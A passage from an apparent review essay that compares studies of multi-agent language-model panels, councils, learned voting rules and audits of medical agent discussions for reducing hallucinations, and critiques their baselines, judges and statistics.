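| Llama-3.2-3B | −10% | +8% | +6% |

None of Llama's changes was distinguishable from noise. In answers that it rewrote for other reasons, it also introduced 0.16 new self-contradictions per answer, compared with 0.06 for GPT-5.4-mini.

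On average, the four models rank in the same order here as they do for the effect of working in a group. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. Jang and colleagues say that the match does not establish a cause, and they note that a group has to find its errors before it can repair them.

Another weakness of the experiment is that the models rewrote only the answers that contained flagged statements, so errors could fall by chance. A model that makes random mistakes in half its answers, and learns nothing from being told, would again make mistakes in half of those it rewrites. That would leave mistakes in a quarter of all answers, half the original rate, though the feedback had no effect. Jang and colleagues could have measured this effect by having the models rewrite the same answers without the flags, but they did not. The effect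 could also favour the better models. On the discharge notes, about 50 of GPT-5.4-mini's 200 answers had flags, compared with about 130 of Llama's, so luck could have improved GPT-5.4-mini's total by a larger proportion.

Another possible explanation for the results is that GPT-5.4-mini's errors are more random than those of the other models. Random errors would disappear on a second attempt, and a group would filter them out for the same reason. If so, the results would reflect the first premise, that errors are scattered, more than skill in revising.

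The study covers one situation in detail. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes and gave them no search or other tools. Except in the tests that swapped the final agent, all agents in a group ran on the same model, and none of the four models used is among the strongest available. The researchers scored one run of each combination. They counted only what a text asserts, so an explanation that leaves out an important finding can still get a perfect score.

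### Council Mode's 35.9%

*Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most prominent favourable result. Its system sends a question to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fourth model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, sorts the claims in their responses into four groups (supported by all three, supported by two, made by only one, and in conflict), then writes an answer. Its instructions forbid it to add claims that none of the three made.

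On 1,200 items from HaluEval, a test with questions, summaries and dialogues, the hallucination rate was 10.7%. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 16.7%. The advertised reduction of 35.9% is the six-point difference divided by 16.7. The baseline is thus a strong one, but it is a single answer from a single model, while the council needs four model calls and costs about 4.2 times as much. The paper's other set-ups show where the gain came from:

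| Set-up | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 16.7% |
| Three copies of GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Three different models, majority vote | 14.2% |
| One model with web search | 12.1% |
| Council | 10.7% |
| Council with web search | 8.9% |

A plain vote among the three models accounts for 2.5 of the six points, and the written synthesis accounts for the other 3.5. Web search gave a single model 4.6 points, about three quarters of the council's gain, at almost no extra cost on the paper's index. An operator who can afford either search or the council, but not both, should probably start with search.

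GPT-5.4 alone had a rate of 19.1%, so combining three copies of it cut its hallucinations by 18%. Jang and colleagues' panel cut those of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini by 14% on the exam questions, so the two studies agree fairly well about GPT models. But Jang and colleagues' panels of DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama had more failed claims on those questions than the same models working alone. Wu and colleagues did not run three copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which would have separated the effect of mixing models from that of extra attempts.

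On TruthfulQA, the council raised the share of truthful answers from 74.8% to 82.6% and the share of informative answers from 88.2% to 91.3%, so the gain in truthfulness does not come from evasive answers.

The exact size of these effects is open to doubt. GPT-5.4 was both a member of the council and the judge that scored it, so the same error could get past it at both stages. Wu and colleagues have not released the answers they scored, so nobody else can rescore them. The figures are also inconsistent in places, with the same quality score of 81.5% listed for Claude Opus 4.6 in one table and for GPT-5.4 in another.

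The paper includes figures for errors in the merging step. In a sample of 500 responses for which at least one expert had been right, the synthesising model misread the experts in 4.2% of cases although all of them were correct, settled a conflict wrongly in 9.6%, and adopted one expert's fabrication in 6.8%. If these categories do not overlap, merging introduced errors into about a fifth of the sample. That is twice the overall hallucination rate on HaluEval, so the sample must have been harder or the standard stricter.

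Wu and colleagues also examined 100 wrong final answers. In 41 of them, one expert had been right and the other two had agreed on something false. In 26, the synthesising model had introduced an error despite having good enough material, and in 19, all three experts had agreed on something false. The remaining 14 involved specialised knowledge that none of the experts had.

### Learning when to distrust the majority

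A learned rule might fix the most common failure in that list, in which a correct minority is outvoted. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small neural network to choose among the answers of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The network uses numbers that describe the answers, rather than reading them as a language model would. These numbers include how similar each answer is to the others, how confident the model that gave it was, how a checking model rated the reasoning, and how accurate the answering model had been on training questions.

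One test used TruthfulQA questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and a non-committal option such as "I don't know". The majority vote chose the falsehood on 36.4% of these questions, the best single model on 33.7%, and the learned rule on 26.1%. The majority vote and the learned rule combined the same three answers, so this test isolates the effect of the rule better than most comparisons do.

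The score, though, counts only wrong option letters as hallucinations, not false statements in the reasoning. Kallem reports that the learned rule often favoured answers that expressed uncertainty when the models disagreed. Some of the reduction therefore comes from choosing these noncommittal answers, which a simple abstention rule might also achieve. Abstention does not explain all of it, because overall accuracy on the TruthfulQA test also rose, from 42.3% with the vote to 50.1% with the learned rule.

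The numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. The test set had only 200 TruthfulQA questions, and fewer may have had both kinds of option, so the gap between 36.4% and 26.1% is about 20 questions at most. Kallem describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817. If some questions appeared twice, the network could have seen test questions in training. One of the paper's case studies also describes most of the models repeating a vaccine myth while two others answer cautiously, which is impossible with three models.

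### Agreement around a false observation

Agents' discussions can show how a false statement gets into a combined answer, which final rates do not. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) followed these discussions in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran six medical multi-agent systems on questions about texts and images, 14,400 cases in all, while a language-model auditor checked each step for ten kinds of failure.

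In one case, an agent looked at a pathology image and chose the right option, but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp. Scoring the first agent's answer would not have revealed this error. The other agents adopted the description, reasoned from a surgical scene that did not exist, and unanimously chose a wrong option. In another case, three specialists all chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the summarising agent attributed the conflict to terminology.

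The auditor found unsupported observations in 16.6% of cases. In 98.4%, at least one agent repeated its first view instead of going back to the evidence, which does no harm when that view is right. In 5.1%, the system kept a wrong majority answer even though a correct minority view had appeared.

The figure for unsupported observations is less precise than its decimal places suggest. To validate the auditor, medical experts reviewed 20 cases it had flagged for this failure and 20 it had not. The published score implies that they confirmed 13 of the flagged cases and found the failure in two of the others. If those proportions held for all the cases, the true rate would be about 19% (65% of the sixth that were flagged plus 10% of the rest). The auditor would then miss nearly half of the cases with unsupported observations, despite its reported average sensitivity of 96.5%. That sensitivity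 comes from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, whereas unflagged cases are far more common in practice. Two failures among 20 unflagged cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Zhu and colleagues compared the accuracy of groups with that of single models and found an uneven effect. The audit shows how a group can spread a false observation, but it does not give a single model's rate of unsupported observations, so it leaves open whether groups make more false observations than single models do.

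Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a defence against this spread. Six agents on different models discussed 1,317 questions over five rounds. The defence lowered the weight of unreliable agents, checked claims against outside sources, and cut off agents that kept making unsupported claims. It reduced the hallucination rate by 39%, from 11.8% to 7.2%, compared with the same kind of group without the defence. This does not show that six defended agents do better than one agent with the same access to sources. A measure of how far the discussion amplified hallucinations also fell, from 1.34 to 1.08, but if 1 means no amplification, the discussion was still amplifying them.

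In *MARCH* (2026), one agent writes an answer and another checks its claims against retrieved documents without seeing the answer itself, so the checker cannot simply follow the first agent's reasoning. The agents are also trained together. Jang and colleagues' groups had neither retrieved documents nor this training. *MARCH* reports substantially lower hallucination rates, with an eight-billion-parameter model competing with much larger ones.

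### Why the results differ

The group's membership explains part of the disagreement. Till and colleagues argue that a mixed group should be less likely to agree on a falsehood than repeated samples of one model. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, however, a Llama group with GPT-5.4-mini as its final agent only matched GPT-5.4-mini alone. The members of Wu and colleagues' council were closer in quality, with individual rates between 16.7% and 20.1%, and the council did better than any of them. This contrast fits the earlier finding that strong, well-matched teams gain most from combining answers, but the two studies used different tasks and judges.

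The rule for combining answers also affects the result. Kallem's network used labelled examples to learn when a majority was likely to be wrong. The panel's two-of-three rule was fixed in advance and stayed the same whether or not the model was reliable on a subject. A learned rule may lose its advantage on new kinds of question or when one of the models is replaced.

The third difference is what the researchers scored. Kallem counted the options that each rule chose, and the earlier experiments in which debate raised accuracy were scored on right answers, so we can learn little from either result about the text that came with the answers. Jang and colleagues scored that text directly. For three of their four models, it contained slightly more errors on average when a group produced it.
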